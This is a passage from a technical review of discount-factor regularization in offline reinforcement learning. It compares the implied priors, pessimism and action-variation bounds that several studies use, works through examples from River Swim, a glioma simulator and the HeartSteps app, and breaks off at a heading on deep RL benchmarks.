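Average-case and worst-case reasoning also differ once ε varies between state-action pairs, because a prior can raise the value of a rarely observed action but a pessimistic penalty can only lower it. Rathnam and colleagues make this point about their own method, which resembles pessimism because it sets a separate weight for each pair. Because its adjustment can be positive, the method does not meet Jin and colleagues' definition of pessimism, and their guarantee does not apply to it.

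A lower discount factor penalizes delay, however much data the agent has. In the earlier choice between the safe four-step route to a reward of 5 and the shortcut that fails 40% of the time, suppose the data contain 90 observations of each step on the safe route and one of the shortcut, all successful. The table compares three planners. The third keeps γ at 0.9 but assumes that each transition leads to the worst state, which is worth 0, with probability 0.5/√n.

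| Method | Safe route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Planning at 0.9 | 3.28 | 4.50 |
| Planning at 0.6 | 0.65 | 3.00 |
| Planning at 0.9 with a share that depends on the data | 2.64 | 2.25 |
| True value at 0.9 | 3.28 | 2.70 |

Ordinary planning overrates the shortcut by a factor of 1.7 and chooses it. Lowering the discount factor makes the agent favor the shortcut even more. Only the planner that accounts for the number of observations chooses the safe route.

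*Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) shows that a pessimistic algorithm can still plan over a long horizon. The algorithm maximizes long-run average reward by planning with a discount factor very close to 1, and it penalizes a state-action pair less when the data contain more observations of that pair. It treats a pair with no data as leading to the lowest-valued state. This is the worst case of Hu and colleagues with ε = 1, applied only to such pairs.

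A penalty based only on counts can be too large. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a review, recommends a penalty that also depends on how much the values of the possible next states vary, because an agent needs few observations when those values are similar. It adds that pessimism is not always best. In bandits, greedy, optimistic and pessimistic choices are all optimal by the worst-case standard, and which does best depends on the dataset.

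Hu and colleagues concede that their form of pessimism is "coarse", because a single parameter affects all state-action pairs, and they attribute its weaker results to this. It also differs from the method of Jin and colleagues in more than precision. If every pair has the same number of observations, a penalty that depends only on that number is the same everywhere, so it changes no choices in a task that never ends, while a lower discount factor still can.

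## Tests with uneven data and with actions that differ

Real datasets rarely contain the same number of observations of every state-action pair. Suppose an agent has tried action A 100 times, reaching a good state 60 times and a bad state 40 times. It has tried action B twice and reached the good state both times. Both actions give the same immediate reward. The estimated probability of reaching the good state is 0.6 for A and 1 for B, so an agent that relies on these estimates picks B.

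A lower discount factor doesn't change this choice. As long as the good state has a higher value than the bad one under γp, B leads A by 0.4γp times the difference between the two states' values, which is positive for every γp above zero. The reason is the size of the implied prior, which at γ = 0.9 and γp = 0.6 is 50 pseudo-counts for A but only 1 for B. If the prior splits them evenly between the two states, the estimates become 0.567 for A and 0.833 for B. The gap shrinks by a third, but B stays ahead.

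A fixed prior worth 10 pseudo-counts, also split evenly, gives estimates of (60 + 5)/110 = 0.591 for A and (2 + 5)/12 = 0.583 for B, so the agent picks A. With only 2 pseudo-counts, the estimates are 0.598 and 0.75, and the agent stays with B. The agent's choice changes at about 8.9 pseudo-counts.

The right choice depends on the environment. A prior worth 2 is correct if success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across actions. Choosing A then lowers the average chance of reaching the good state by 0.15. A prior worth 10 is correct if the probabilities cluster around one half, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, but choosing B then lowers that chance by only 0.008. So in this case the lower discount factor does little harm even when it leads to the wrong choice.

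The harm is greater if A has succeeded 90 times in 100. Both priors now favor A, by 0.14 and 0.28, while an agent with a lower discount factor still picks B. A fixed prior can also fail. If B's true success rate is 100% and A's is 60%, the agent with 10 pseudo-counts loses 0.4 by choosing A.

### How much unevenness it takes

To see how often such mistakes occur, suppose the success probabilities of A and B are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The table gives the average loss in the chance of reaching the good state, compared with an agent that knows both probabilities. Ties are broken at random.

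| Method | 100 and 2 observations | 7 and 3 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Lower discount factor, any γp above 0 | 0.041 | 0.031 |
| Fixed prior worth 2 pseudo-counts | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| Fixed prior worth 10 pseudo-counts | 0.030 | 0.029 |

The best fixed prior cuts the loss by nearly half when one action has 50 times as much data as the other, but by only 9% when the counts are 7 and 3. This example favors the fixed prior, because the prior's average of one half is exactly right and lowering the discount factor can't help when there is only a single decision. It still suggests that a test needs very uneven data to show the full loss from the implied prior.

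### Simulations with a fixed uniform prior

In three small environments, Rathnam and colleagues compared planning with a lower discount factor to planning with a uniform prior that had the same number of pseudo-counts for every state-action pair. They drew 5,000 datasets and estimated the transition model from each, assuming that the agent knew the rewards. They measured the planning loss averaged over states.

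One environment was the family of random MDPs from Jiang and colleagues, with ten states and two actions, chosen because a lower discount factor was known to help there. Another was River Swim, a row of six states in which the agent can always move left, toward a small reward, or try to swim right against a current, toward a larger one. The last was GridWorld, a version of the 4×4 grid from Amit and colleagues without the option to stay. In this version, a failed move takes the agent to another square, which the researchers picked at random for each starting square when they built the grid.

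They first used datasets with equal counts for every pair in the random MDPs. The two methods had identical losses at every ε, as their theorem requires, so any later difference between them in the same setup must come from unequal counts.

For the main comparison, the researchers drew the state and action of each transition uniformly at random, so the counts varied by chance. The fixed prior generally had a lower loss across a range of regularization strengths. They describe its loss as "significantly lower" in the random MDPs and River Swim, and "similar" in GridWorld.

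The paper shows the losses only as curves, so the ranges below are the lowest and highest labels on the loss axes of its figures. They indicate the scale of the results but not the loss of either method. The last row is for a cancer simulator that the researchers tested separately.

| Environment | States | Actions | Labels on the loss axis | Fixed prior against lower discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
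| Random MDPs | 10 | 2 | 2.40 to 2.85 | Clearly better |
| River Swim | 6 | 2 | 6 to 30 | Clearly better |
| GridWorld | 16 | 4 | 36.6 to 38.4 | Similar |
| Cancer simulator | 256 | 2 | 240 to 300 | Similar |

In River Swim the highest label is five times the lowest, so the choice of method and strength can matter a lot. In GridWorld the labels differ by only 5%, partly because every method did badly. If γ was 0.99, as in the paper's other examples, a loss of 37 is equivalent to losing 0.37 of reward at every step, when the best square gives a reward of 1. GridWorld is therefore weak evidence that uneven data are harmless, because the task may have been too hard for any of these methods with the data available.

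An earlier (2023) version of the study used a different third environment, called Loop. Its nine states form two loops that share one state, and going around one loop gives twice as much reward as going around the other. In that version, the researchers reported that the fixed prior did better in all three environments. But the loss axis for Loop runs only from 5.70 to 6.00, so the improvement in Loop was small.

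### Why River Swim is sensitive

In River Swim, the agent has to swim right through every state in the row to reach the large reward, so an estimated success probability of zero for any one of those moves makes the reward appear unreachable. Such an estimate usually comes from having little data. If each attempt succeeds a third of the time, two attempts will both fail 44% of the time, but eight will all fail only 4% of the time.

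A fixed prior has the most influence on the moves the agent has tried least. With 10 pseudo-counts, it supplies 83% of the estimate for a move with 2 observations and 56% for one with 8. If the agent has tried swimming right twice and left eight times, the prior gives swimming right a larger chance than swimming left of ending in a random state, which is on average closer to the large reward than the left end is. This can be enough to keep the agent trying to swim right.

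A lower discount factor gives both moves the same chance of leading to a random state, so it provides no reason to prefer either. The agent still treats the route as blocked and turns back toward the small reward. This probably explains the large gap in River Swim, although Rathnam and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

The advantage depends on where the rewards are. If the rarely tried move led away from the large reward, the same prior would make that move look too good.

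### Equal strength and best strength

It is not obvious what comparing the methods at equal ε means, because a lower discount factor has one ε for all state-action pairs, whereas a fixed prior has a different one for each count. Plotting both methods on one axis requires converting the strength of the prior into a single number, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers did this. A different conversion would move the fixed prior's curve left or right and change the gap at any given ε.

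The two ends of the axis don't depend on the conversion. Both methods use the raw frequencies with no regularization and ignore the future at full strength, so they can differ only in between.

Comparing the lowest points on the two curves avoids the problem of conversion and shows which method does better when each is well tuned. The paper doesn't state these minimums. A lower loss across a range of strengths could mean that the fixed prior has a lower minimum, or only that its loss rises less when the strength is badly chosen.

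Some indirect evidence suggests that the fixed prior's best setting beats the best discount factor, though it doesn't show by how much. Rathnam and colleagues report that their own method, which sets a separate weight for each state-action pair, beat discount regularization and either came close to the fixed prior or beat it. If their method beat discount regularization at every ε, then the fixed prior's best setting also beat the best discount factor wherever it did at least as well as their method.

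Even if one method really does have a lower minimum loss, that advantage might be hard to exploit, because an agent can't measure the true loss. Rathnam and colleagues point out that regularization is most useful when there are only a few observations per state-action pair, too few to set some aside for choosing a regularization strength. A method that works acceptably across a wide range of strengths may therefore be more valuable than one with a slightly lower minimum.

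### How uneven the data were

Drawing states and actions uniformly at random produces only mild unevenness, and Rathnam and colleagues say that their data were "not heavily skewed away from uniform". They don't state how many transitions each dataset contained. With an average of 5 observations per state-action pair, about three quarters of the pairs would have between 3 and 7. With an average of 50, three quarters would have between about 42 and 58, and the two methods would be nearly the same.

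The fixed prior did better even under these conditions, which supports their argument. A hospital's records or a robot's logs can easily contain a hundred times as many examples of a standard action as of an unusual one, and the implied prior should then do more harm. But these simulations don't show how large that harm would be, because they did not vary how uneven the data was.

The choice of method also matters only until there is enough data. The researchers ran further River Swim simulations, mainly to compare planning from a model with learning values directly. They used 2 to 17 trajectories of 20 steps each, an average of about 3 to 28 observations per state-action pair. The lowest label on the loss axis is 15 for 2 trajectories but zero for 8 or more, so at least one plotted method or setting came close to the optimal policy with moderate data. They concluded that regularization was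 no longer necessary once there was enough data for the direct methods to do well.

### When actions lead to different places

The implied prior also assumes that all actions lead to the same places, which can be wrong even when the counts are equal. This assumption is false in River Swim, where one action moves the agent left and the other tries to move it right.

Rathnam and colleagues tested a "left/right" prior that reflects how the actions differ. Under this prior, one action always moves the agent left and the other always moves it right. Planning with it produced a lower loss than planning with a uniform prior or a lower discount factor.

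The left/right prior doesn't describe River Swim accurately, since the current often defeats an attempt to swim right. Suppose an attempt succeeds 35% of the time and the agent has seen one success in three tries. With ε = 1/3, a uniform prior over the six states gives an estimate of 0.28, and the left/right prior gives 0.56. The uniform prior's estimate is much closer to the truth, but it is too low, which makes the large reward look harder to reach. Overestimating the chance of moving right still leads to the best policy, while a smaller underestimate may not, as Rathnam and colleagues point out in a footnote.

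An agent with this prior hardly needs data. If swimming right always worked, the agent could get from the left end to the right end in five moves, and at γ = 0.99 that delay would reduce the large reward's value by only 5%. So the prior alone is enough to make the agent swim right, which is the optimal policy. The test shows that a prior with the right kind of knowledge can do much better than one that treats all actions alike. It is less useful for measuring the harm from a lower discount factor, because the competing prior comes close to specifying the optimal policy.

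The appendix of the 2023 study describes a more controlled experiment. The researchers built a loop of ten states, with high rewards in three adjacent states. One action usually kept the agent in its current state, and the other usually made it leave. The researchers could vary how random leaving was and, by mixing the two actions' effects, how similar the actions were.

They compared a uniform prior with ε-greedy planning, Arumugam and colleagues' method, which assumes that a fixed share of actions are random. ε-greedy planning mixes each action with the others available in the same state, so it suits an environment where actions have similar effects but states differ. A uniform prior suits an environment where the agent often ends up in a random state whatever it does.

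The method whose assumption was closer to the environment had the lower loss. This is better evidence than the left/right test because the researchers changed the environment while keeping the same two methods. They did not test a lower discount factor here, but it would have matched the uniform prior exactly if the counts were equal, so the result probably applies to it too.

The Loop environment fits the same pattern. The agent's chosen action took effect only half the time and a random action replaced it otherwise, which is exactly what ε-greedy planning assumes. When the researchers added ε-greedy planning to the comparison, the lowest label on the loss axis fell from 5.70 to 5.55. This suggests ε-greedy planning had a lower loss than the other methods, although the paper doesn't report the figure.

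### A simulated cancer treatment

The largest test simulated low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumor, under treatment with the chemotherapy drug TMZ. Ribba and colleagues developed the underlying model in 2012. They based its structure on 21 patients, fitted the TMZ version to 24 patients, and held out 96 others for validation.

Rathnam and colleagues described each state by the concentration of the drug and three measurements of tumor tissue. They divided each of these into four ranges, which makes 256 possible states. Every month the agent decided whether to give the drug. Its reward was the reduction in the tumor's size minus a penalty for treatment. In the data, each month's decision was random, with a fixed probability of treatment.

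They varied that probability, the size of the penalty, the randomness of the transitions and the noise in the starting state. Across these variations, the fixed prior and the lower discount factor performed similarly. Both did considerably worse when ε was badly chosen.

This result counts against the idea that uneven data are a serious problem for discount regularization in particular. The data were probably more uneven here than in the small environments. Tumors and drug concentrations change gradually, so a simulated patient visits some of the 256 states often and others rarely or never. If the probability of treatment is 0.9, the data also contain about nine times as many treated months as untreated ones.

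However, both methods assume that a large tumor is equally likely to be in any of 256 states a month later, which fits this simulator badly. Distributing this belief better across state-action pairs may not help much if the belief is so far from the truth. Dividing states into coarse ranges adds another error that neither method addresses, and the 2023 study acknowledges that this can cause problems. The simulator results show that replacing a lower discount factor with a fixed uniform prior isn't always worth the trouble, but not whether a more realistic prior would be.

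### Data collected by a policy

Rathnam and colleagues had looked for an effect of uneven data in their 2021 comparison, with a less clear result. They tested a uniform prior, a lower discount factor and ε-greedy planning in three environments, again with 5,000 datasets for each setup:

- Interconnected Grid has many connections between its states, and they expected the uniform prior to do best.
- Cliff Walk has a reward of −100 for falling off a cliff and −1 for any other move, and they expected ε-greedy planning to do best because it makes the agent more careful.
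- Two Goals has a reward of 0.10 at one end of a line and 1 at the other, and they expected a lower discount factor to do best.

They also predicted how the methods would rank on uneven data. The uniform prior should come first, because its weight depends on the count for each state-action pair. ε-greedy planning should come second, because its assumed distribution at least differs between states, and the lower discount factor should come last.

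The worked case raises a doubt about ε-greedy planning's middle place. When the planner assumes that some actions are random, it pulls the estimates for A and B toward their average success rate of 0.8. If it assumes that one third of actions are random, A's estimate becomes 0.67 and B's becomes 0.93. B stays ahead unless the planner assumes that all actions are random, so ε-greedy planning doesn't correct for the difference in counts either.

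The data in this study came from whole trajectories, usually 15 of 10 steps each (25 of 20 steps each in Cliff Walk). When all actions in the data were random, the predictions for the three environments held, though less clearly in Interconnected Grid. The researchers then made the data more uneven by taking a growing share of the actions from the optimal policy and by restricting where the trajectories could start.

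Collecting data with the optimal policy changed the results, but not as the researchers had predicted. In Cliff Walk, a different method performed best once the data were not fully random. In Two Goals, all forms of regularization stopped helping as more of the data came from the optimal policy. Restricting the starting states did not greatly change how the methods ranked. The researchers called the effect of uneven data "inconclusive".

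This study could have missed a real effect for at least two reasons. Data from the optimal policy are uneven, but they are concentrated on the actions the agent most needs to know about. That can make planning easier and so hide any harm from a badly distributed prior. The loss also gave more weight to states where trajectories were more likely to start, so restricting the starting states changed the measure as well as the data.

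The treatment of missing data is a more serious problem. In this study the agent also had to estimate rewards, and it assigned a reward of 0.5 to any state-action pair it had never observed. In Cliff Walk, where every move before the goal has an average reward of −1 or lower, any untried action looks better than all the tried ones. In Two Goals, an untried action looks five times as rewarding as reaching the smaller goal. More uneven data produces more of these falsely attractive actions. None of the three methods corrects this, because none of them changes the estimated rewards.

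With random actions, the uniform prior did better in Interconnected Grid, and the lower discount factor did better in Two Goals. Given the later theorem, the structure of the environment can't by itself explain this difference. Unequal counts could explain it, and so could differences in how the methods handled the end of a task. If unequal counts are the reason, uneven data favored the lower discount factor in Two Goals.

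The 2021 study also measured how far each regularized transition model was from the true one. A smaller error did not consistently go with a smaller loss, which agrees with the left/right test in River Swim. Showing that the implied prior makes the model less accurate therefore does not show that it increases the loss, because a mistake about a transition matters only if it changes the agent's choice of action.

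### Separating the possible causes

Amit and colleagues' results with L2 regularization suggest that uneven data may make any form of regularization, not only a lower discount factor, less effective.

Hu and colleagues expect a lower discount factor to help more when data coverage is poor, which seems to conflict with Amit and colleagues' results. But Hu and colleagues studied an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state, so it tends to choose actions whose values it has overestimated. Amit and colleagues tested uneven data only on value estimates for a fixed policy, which involves no such selection.

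The studies also compare a lower discount factor against different baselines. Amit and colleagues and Hu and colleagues compare it with no regularization, while Rathnam and colleagues compare it with a fixed prior. Uneven data could easily make a lower discount factor better than no regularization but worse than a fixed prior.

An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the total amount of data constant and changing only its distribution. For example, the agent could observe 200 transitions from each random MDP with ten states and two actions. In the even condition, every state-action pair would have 10 observations. In the most uneven condition, half the pairs would have 19 and the other half 1. The agent would know the rewards, which would avoid the 2021 study's problem with untried actions.

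The experiment would need to assign the large counts at random in some runs and to the optimal policy's actions in others. This would separate the effect of uneven data from the effect of covering the important actions well. It would also need to vary how much the actions differ, as in the ten-state loop, because differences between actions might be enough to make a uniform prior fail.

In each condition, the researchers would compare an unregularized planner with one that uses a lower discount factor and one that uses a fixed uniform prior. They would choose the best strength for each regularizer on one set of environments and measure every planner's loss on another. As a benchmark, they could add a planner whose prior matches how they generated the environments.

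If lack of information is the main problem, the loss of all four planners should rise as the data become more uneven, and the gap between the lower discount factor and the fixed prior should stay small. If the implied prior is the cause, that gap should be zero with equal counts and grow steadily as the counts become more uneven. If the cause is differences between actions, both methods should do worse than the benchmark even when every pair has 10 observations.

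## Environments in which a short horizon does little harm

A prior that treats all actions alike fits River Swim badly, but it would be close to the truth if actions barely affected which state came next. Starting with an accurate model helps show how close the prior has to be, because any loss then comes from the short horizon alone.

### Where the optimal policy stops changing

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) builds on Blackwell's 1962 result and defines the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest value above which the set of optimal policies no longer changes. With an accurate model, planning at any γp above it gives a policy that is also optimal for the task's own γ, even if that γ is much closer to 1.

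A reward of 1 now and a reward of 5 after four steps are equally good at a discount factor of about 0.67, which is the Blackwell discount factor for this choice. If each step of waiting has a 30% chance of failing, the Blackwell discount factor rises to about 0.96. Taking the 1 is then best at a discount factor of 0.9 and at every lower one, so even an agent with γp = 0 loses nothing. Staying above the Blackwell discount factor is therefore sufficient to avoid a loss, but not necessary.

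The best policy can change more than once as the discount factor rises. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, the first action gives a reward of 1 immediately, the second gives 6 after one step and −8 after two, and the third gives 8/3 and −16/9 at those same steps. The first action is best below 0.25, the second is best between 0.25 and 0.5, and the first is best again above 0.5. The third ties with the first at 0.75, which makes 0.75 the Blackwell discount factor. If the true discount factor is 0.9, an agent that plans with 0.4 takes the second action and loses 2.08 compared with the best action, while an agent that plans with 0.2 takes the first and loses nothing. So a longer planning horizon can do more harm than a shorter one, even with a perfect model.

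General bounds on the Blackwell discount factor are of little practical use. The bound that Grand-Clément and Petrik prove depends on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the probabilities. For the six-state waiting example, it places the Blackwell discount factor below 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁶⁸. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) prove tighter bounds, but they also cite environments with n states in which the corresponding effective horizon grows roughly as 2^(n/3), which is about a thousand steps for 30 states. Lefebvre and Durand point out that a handful of states can be enough to raise the threshold for the whole environment.

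### Action variation and value-function variation

Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for properties of an environment that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. One is the action variation, the largest difference that the choice of action can make to the distribution over next states:

δ = max over s, a, a′ of Σ | P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a′) |.

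It is 0 if, in every state, all actions have the same distribution over next states. It is 2 if some state has two actions that never lead to the same next state, which is common in deterministic environments.

Another is the value-function variation, κ, which is the largest difference between the values of any two states for an agent that plans with γp and follows the resulting optimal policy. If rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, κ is at most Rmax/(1 − γp).

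Together they limit the loss from planning with γp in an accurate model:

loss ≤ κ × (γ − γp)/(1 − γ) × (δ/2) / (1 − γ(1 − δ/2)).

The proof, which Lefebvre and Durand reproduce, splits a policy's value under γ into two parts. The first is its value under γp, which the agent's computed policy maximizes. The second is γ − γp times a discounted sum of the values, under γp, of the states the policy will visit. The agent can therefore lose only by reaching worse states later. After k steps, the state distributions under the two policies overlap by at least (1 − δ/2)ᵏ, and where they don't overlap, the difference in value is at most κ. Summing over the steps gives the bound.

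When δ = 2 and κ is at its maximum, the formula reduces to the horizon term from the 2015 bound on the planning loss. In the waiting example, with γp = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, δ is 2 and κ is 5. The new bound is then 15, the horizon term is 37.5, and the actual loss is 2.28.

The last factor in the formula shows how much a small action variation helps. It equals 1 when δ is 2.

| Action variation δ | Factor at γ = 0.9 | Factor at γ = 0.99 |
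|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Actions that seem to have little effect at each step can still matter a great deal in a long task. When γ is 0.99, an action variation δ of 0.2 hardly lowers the bound, because rewards count over about a hundred steps and two policies that overlap by 90% after one step may overlap by only 35% after ten. To halve the bound, δ/2 must be roughly as small as 1 − γ.

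Liu and Brunskill use a similar measure to study exploration in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018). If actions have similar effects, an agent that acts at random covers the environment almost as well as one that explores deliberately. Their condition also involves a time scale, since δ must be at most 2/(5D), where D is the expected number of steps between the two states hardest to travel between. Random data should leave fewer gaps in such environments, so uneven data may do less harm there too.

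Low action variation is good evidence that a short horizon is safe, but high action variation is only weak evidence that it does harm, because the measure treats any two distinct states as completely different. If one treatment moves a patient from 50 to 51 on a health scale and another leaves the patient at 50, δ is 2, even if the two scores have almost the same value. κ doesn't correct for this, because it compares the best and worst states in the whole environment.

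### The link to the implied prior

None of these papers connects action variation to the implied prior, but the connection follows directly from the definitions. Suppose a planner replaces a share ε of every transition distribution with the same distribution ν. For any two actions in a state, the ν terms cancel:

[ (1 − ε) P(s′ | s, a) + ε ν(s′) ] − [ (1 − ε) P(s′ | s, a′) + ε ν(s′) ] = (1 − ε) [ P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a′) ].

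The action variation of the planner's model is therefore (1 − ε)δ. Lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.6 leads to the same policy as assuming that the next-state distributions of different actions differ by a third less than in the estimated model. At γp = 0, the equivalent assumption is that all actions in a state have the same next-state distribution.

When δ = 0, this belief is exactly right about actions. The implied prior may still be wrong about states, since under it, every state leads to the same places. That error is harmless here because the agent's choices can't affect which states it visits.

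The belief can also improve a model when δ is above zero, because small samples exaggerate the differences between actions. Suppose two actions each lead to one of two states with equal probability, so the true action variation is zero. With two observations of each action, the estimated action variation is 0.75 on average. Replacing a third of the model reduces this to 0.5, which is still too high. With 50 observations of each action, the average estimate is about 0.16 and needs much less correction, but a fixed γp still removes a third.

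### A bound for estimated models

The bound of Jiang, Singh and Tewari assumes an accurate model. Lefebvre and Durand tighten it and extend it to estimated models. Write B(δ) for the right-hand side of that bound. Their Theorem 1 then becomes

planning loss ≤ B(δ₁) + B(δ₂) + ℓ × (1 − γp)/(1 − γ).

- δ₁ is the action variation counted only in states where the best policies under γp and γ choose different actions, and only between those two actions.
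- δ₂ is the same quantity for the policies that γp produces in the true model and in the estimated model.
- ℓ is the largest value lost in any state, measured under γp in the true environment, by using the estimated model's policy.

The first term bounds the bias, which is the loss from the short horizon when the model is accurate. The other two terms bound the variance, the further loss from estimating the model. They disappear once the data are good enough to produce the right policy for γp. Lefebvre and Durand use the Blackwell discount factor in place of γ, but the algebra works for any γ above γp.

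The waiting example shows how counting only the decisions that change can tighten the bound. An agent that plans with γp = 0.7 still waits, so δ₁ and the bias bound are both zero, which matches the actual loss. The original bound is 10. At γp = 0.6 the agent takes the reward of 1 instead of waiting, and both bounds are 15.

For the planning loss as a whole, the new bound is not always tighter than the 2015 one. It multiplies ℓ by the ratio of the effective horizons, which is 4 for γp = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, and it adds the term B(δ₂). It is tighter when

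ℓ ≤ Rmax/(1 − γp) − κ [ f(δ₁) + f(δ₂) ], where f(δ) = (δ/2) / (1 − γ(1 − δ/2)).

The printed condition omits a division by two that the appendix derivation includes. Lefebvre and Durand checked the condition in random MDPs with 1, 5, 25 or 50 samples of each state-action pair. They plot the share of MDPs that meet it on an axis from 80% to 100%, so the new bound was tighter in most of them. But the 2015 bound is so loose that a tighter one can still be far from the actual loss.

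A practitioner who lacks the true model cannot use either bound to choose a discount factor. To calculate δ₁, they must know where the short-horizon policy differs from the optimal one, and if they knew that, they would not need a bound. Estimating the ordinary action variation from data is unreliable because, as noted above, small samples exaggerate it, and taking the maximum over many states makes this worse. Lefebvre and Durand acknowledge the problem and present their theorem as a guide to judgment.

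Their example is a recommender system, which they say can safely ignore the future if current recommendations don't affect how later ones turn out. They attribute this to low value-function variation (κ), but the relevant property is low action variation. If some customers are worth far more than others, κ is large, but a system that considers only the current customer is still optimal if its recommendations don't influence who comes next or what they want.

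### When the agent sees only part of the state

Many agents have to act on incomplete information, such as noisy sensor readings. In a partially observable MDP, which models this situation, the agent receives observations that depend on the state and chooses its actions based on its past observations. Lefebvre and Durand assume that the agent can condense this history into one of a finite number of summaries without losing information about the current state. The summaries then serve as the states of an ordinary MDP, which has its own action variation and value-function variation.

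The action variation between summaries is provably never larger than in the underlying environment. Suppose an agent can't tell which of two equally likely rooms it is in. In one room the left door leads to the kitchen and the right door to the garden, and in the other room the doors are reversed. The action variation is 2 in either room but 0 for the agent, because, given what it knows, each door is equally likely to lead to the kitchen or the garden.

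The value-function variation between summaries is at most the underlying κ plus Δ, where Δ is an upper bound on the value lost by acting on summaries instead of the true state. This bound on the variation is smaller if the summaries imply overlapping beliefs about the state, but Lefebvre and Durand concede that it is often loose. Their theorem compares upper bounds on the bias from a short horizon. A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller bias, so the theorem doesn't prove their inference that partial observability reduces the bias.

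To test this more directly, they drew 10,000 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and three possible next states for each state-action pair. They then merged the states of each MDP into 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 observations. To find the Blackwell discount factor, they lowered the discount factor from 1 in steps of 0.01 until the optimal policy changed.

With fewer observations, the Blackwell discount factor tended to be lower, and planning with a short horizon lost a smaller share of the achievable value. With only one observation, the best planning discount factor was zero, because both actions lead back to that observation and differ only in immediate reward. The action variation fell as predicted. The value-function variation usually fell too, but at high discount factors it was sometimes larger than in the original MDP.

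The agent in these experiments used only its latest observation and treated all the states that could have produced it as equally likely. This generally discards useful information from earlier observations, which the theorem assumes the agent keeps. The measure of loss also compares the agent only with the best policy in the merged problem. By this measure, an agent that can't distinguish any states loses nothing by ignoring the future, though it might earn much more reward with better sensors.

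A final experiment used CartPole, a simulation in which the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. The agent earns a reward of 1 per step, for up to 500 steps. Lefebvre and Durand trained agents with PPO, a common deep reinforcement learning algorithm, at discount factors of 0, 0.24, 0.49, 0.73 and 0.98. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0, 0.1 or 1 to the agent's observations of the state. For each of the 15 combinations, they trained ten agents and tested each agent on 100 new random seeds.

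Without noise, agents with the highest discount factor earned the most reward. At a noise level of 0.1, a shorter horizon could do better, and at 1 no agent learned the task. The reduction in bias that the researchers cite can't fully explain the result at 0.1, because less bias can at best make a short horizon as good as a long one. The shorter horizon must also have reduced the errors that came from learning, which the experiment doesn't measure separately.

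### Treatment burden in health and education

Applied researchers with little data often use contextual bandits, which optimize only the immediate reward. Lefebvre and Durand cite work on adapting cancer treatment in mice as one example. Scarce data may justify accepting some bias, but the bias could still be large. A treatment is supposed to change a patient's condition, and an exercise what a student knows. If the action variation were zero, neither would work. A short horizon can still be adequate in these fields if the immediate reward is a good measure of long-term progress.

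HeartSteps, a mobile app that encourages physical activity, is a well-documented case in which the designers considered this problem. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) presents the learning algorithm for the app's second version, designed for a 90-day trial with people with blood pressure in the stage 1 hypertension range. Five times a day, the algorithm decides whether to send a suggestion, such as taking a short walk. The reward is the logarithm of the person's step count over the next 30 minutes.

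A suggestion tends to increase activity right away but may reduce it later, as people get used to the messages or tire of them. In the first HeartSteps study, suggestions became less effective over time. Liao and colleagues reviewed earlier mobile health studies on exercise, stress and weight loss and found that most of the algorithms considered only the immediate reward. They acknowledge that such algorithms learn faster because their estimates are less noisy, but warn that these algorithms may send too many suggestions and do worse overall.

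As a hypothetical example of a delayed effect, suppose a suggestion adds 1 to the immediate reward but lowers the next reward by 0.1, and that this reduction shrinks by 5% at each later decision. The total discounted reduction is 0.1γ/(1 − 0.95γ), which is 0 at a discount factor of 0, 0.62 at 0.9 and 1.66 at 0.99. Sending every suggestion is therefore best when the discount factor is below about 0.95, and sending none is best above that. If the task has γ = 0.99, an algorithm that ignores future rewards wrongly sends every suggestion and loses 0.66 on each one.

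Liao and colleagues summarized a person's recent suggestions in a single number, the dosage, rather than ignoring the future or trying to learn a full transition model. At each decision time, the algorithm multiplies the previous dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the person has received a suggestion since the last decision. A suggestion's contribution to the dosage halves in just under three days.

To estimate the delayed cost, the algorithm plans in a simplified MDP where actions affect future rewards only through the dosage. It assumes that everything else about the person's situation, such as location and weather, varies independently from one decision to the next. This sets the action variation described above to zero for everything except the dosage. The designers defined the dosage, so the algorithm hardly needs to learn how it changes. This avoids most of the error in estimating transitions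 while still allowing suggestions to have a lasting effect.

Each night, the algorithm solves this small MDP and calculates how much a suggestion would reduce future rewards at each dosage. The next day, it estimates the probability that the immediate benefit exceeds this reduction and sends a suggestion with that probability, kept between 10% and 80%. Setting the reduction to zero would make the method an ordinary contextual bandit.

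The algorithm still has a discount factor, which Liao and colleagues treat as a tuning parameter. They built a simulator from the first study's data and proposed choosing the discount factor that produced the most total reward in it. They used the same method to tune how much weight to give new estimates of future value relative to estimates from the first study. The first study's estimates act much like a prior, but this prior comes from real people's data and distinguishes between sending a suggestion and not sending one.

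The quality of this tuning depends on how well the simulator represents the people in the trial. The first study followed 37 healthy, sedentary adults for 42 days, while the trial was more than twice as long and enrolled people with high blood pressure. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey that uses HeartSteps as a case study, notes that the target population, technology and message content have changed over four deployments. A discount factor that worked in one deployment may therefore be too low for the next, especially if the new participants tire of the messages more quickly.

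## Results on deep reinforcement learning benchmarks

Most of the results so far come from environments small enough to list every state. A simulated robot has joint angles and speeds that vary continuously, so an agent can't count its visits to each state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network estimates the values and generalizes from states in the data to similar ones. Two studies, from 2020 and 2022, tested whether a lower discount factor still helps in this setting.

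### Simulated robots with limited experience

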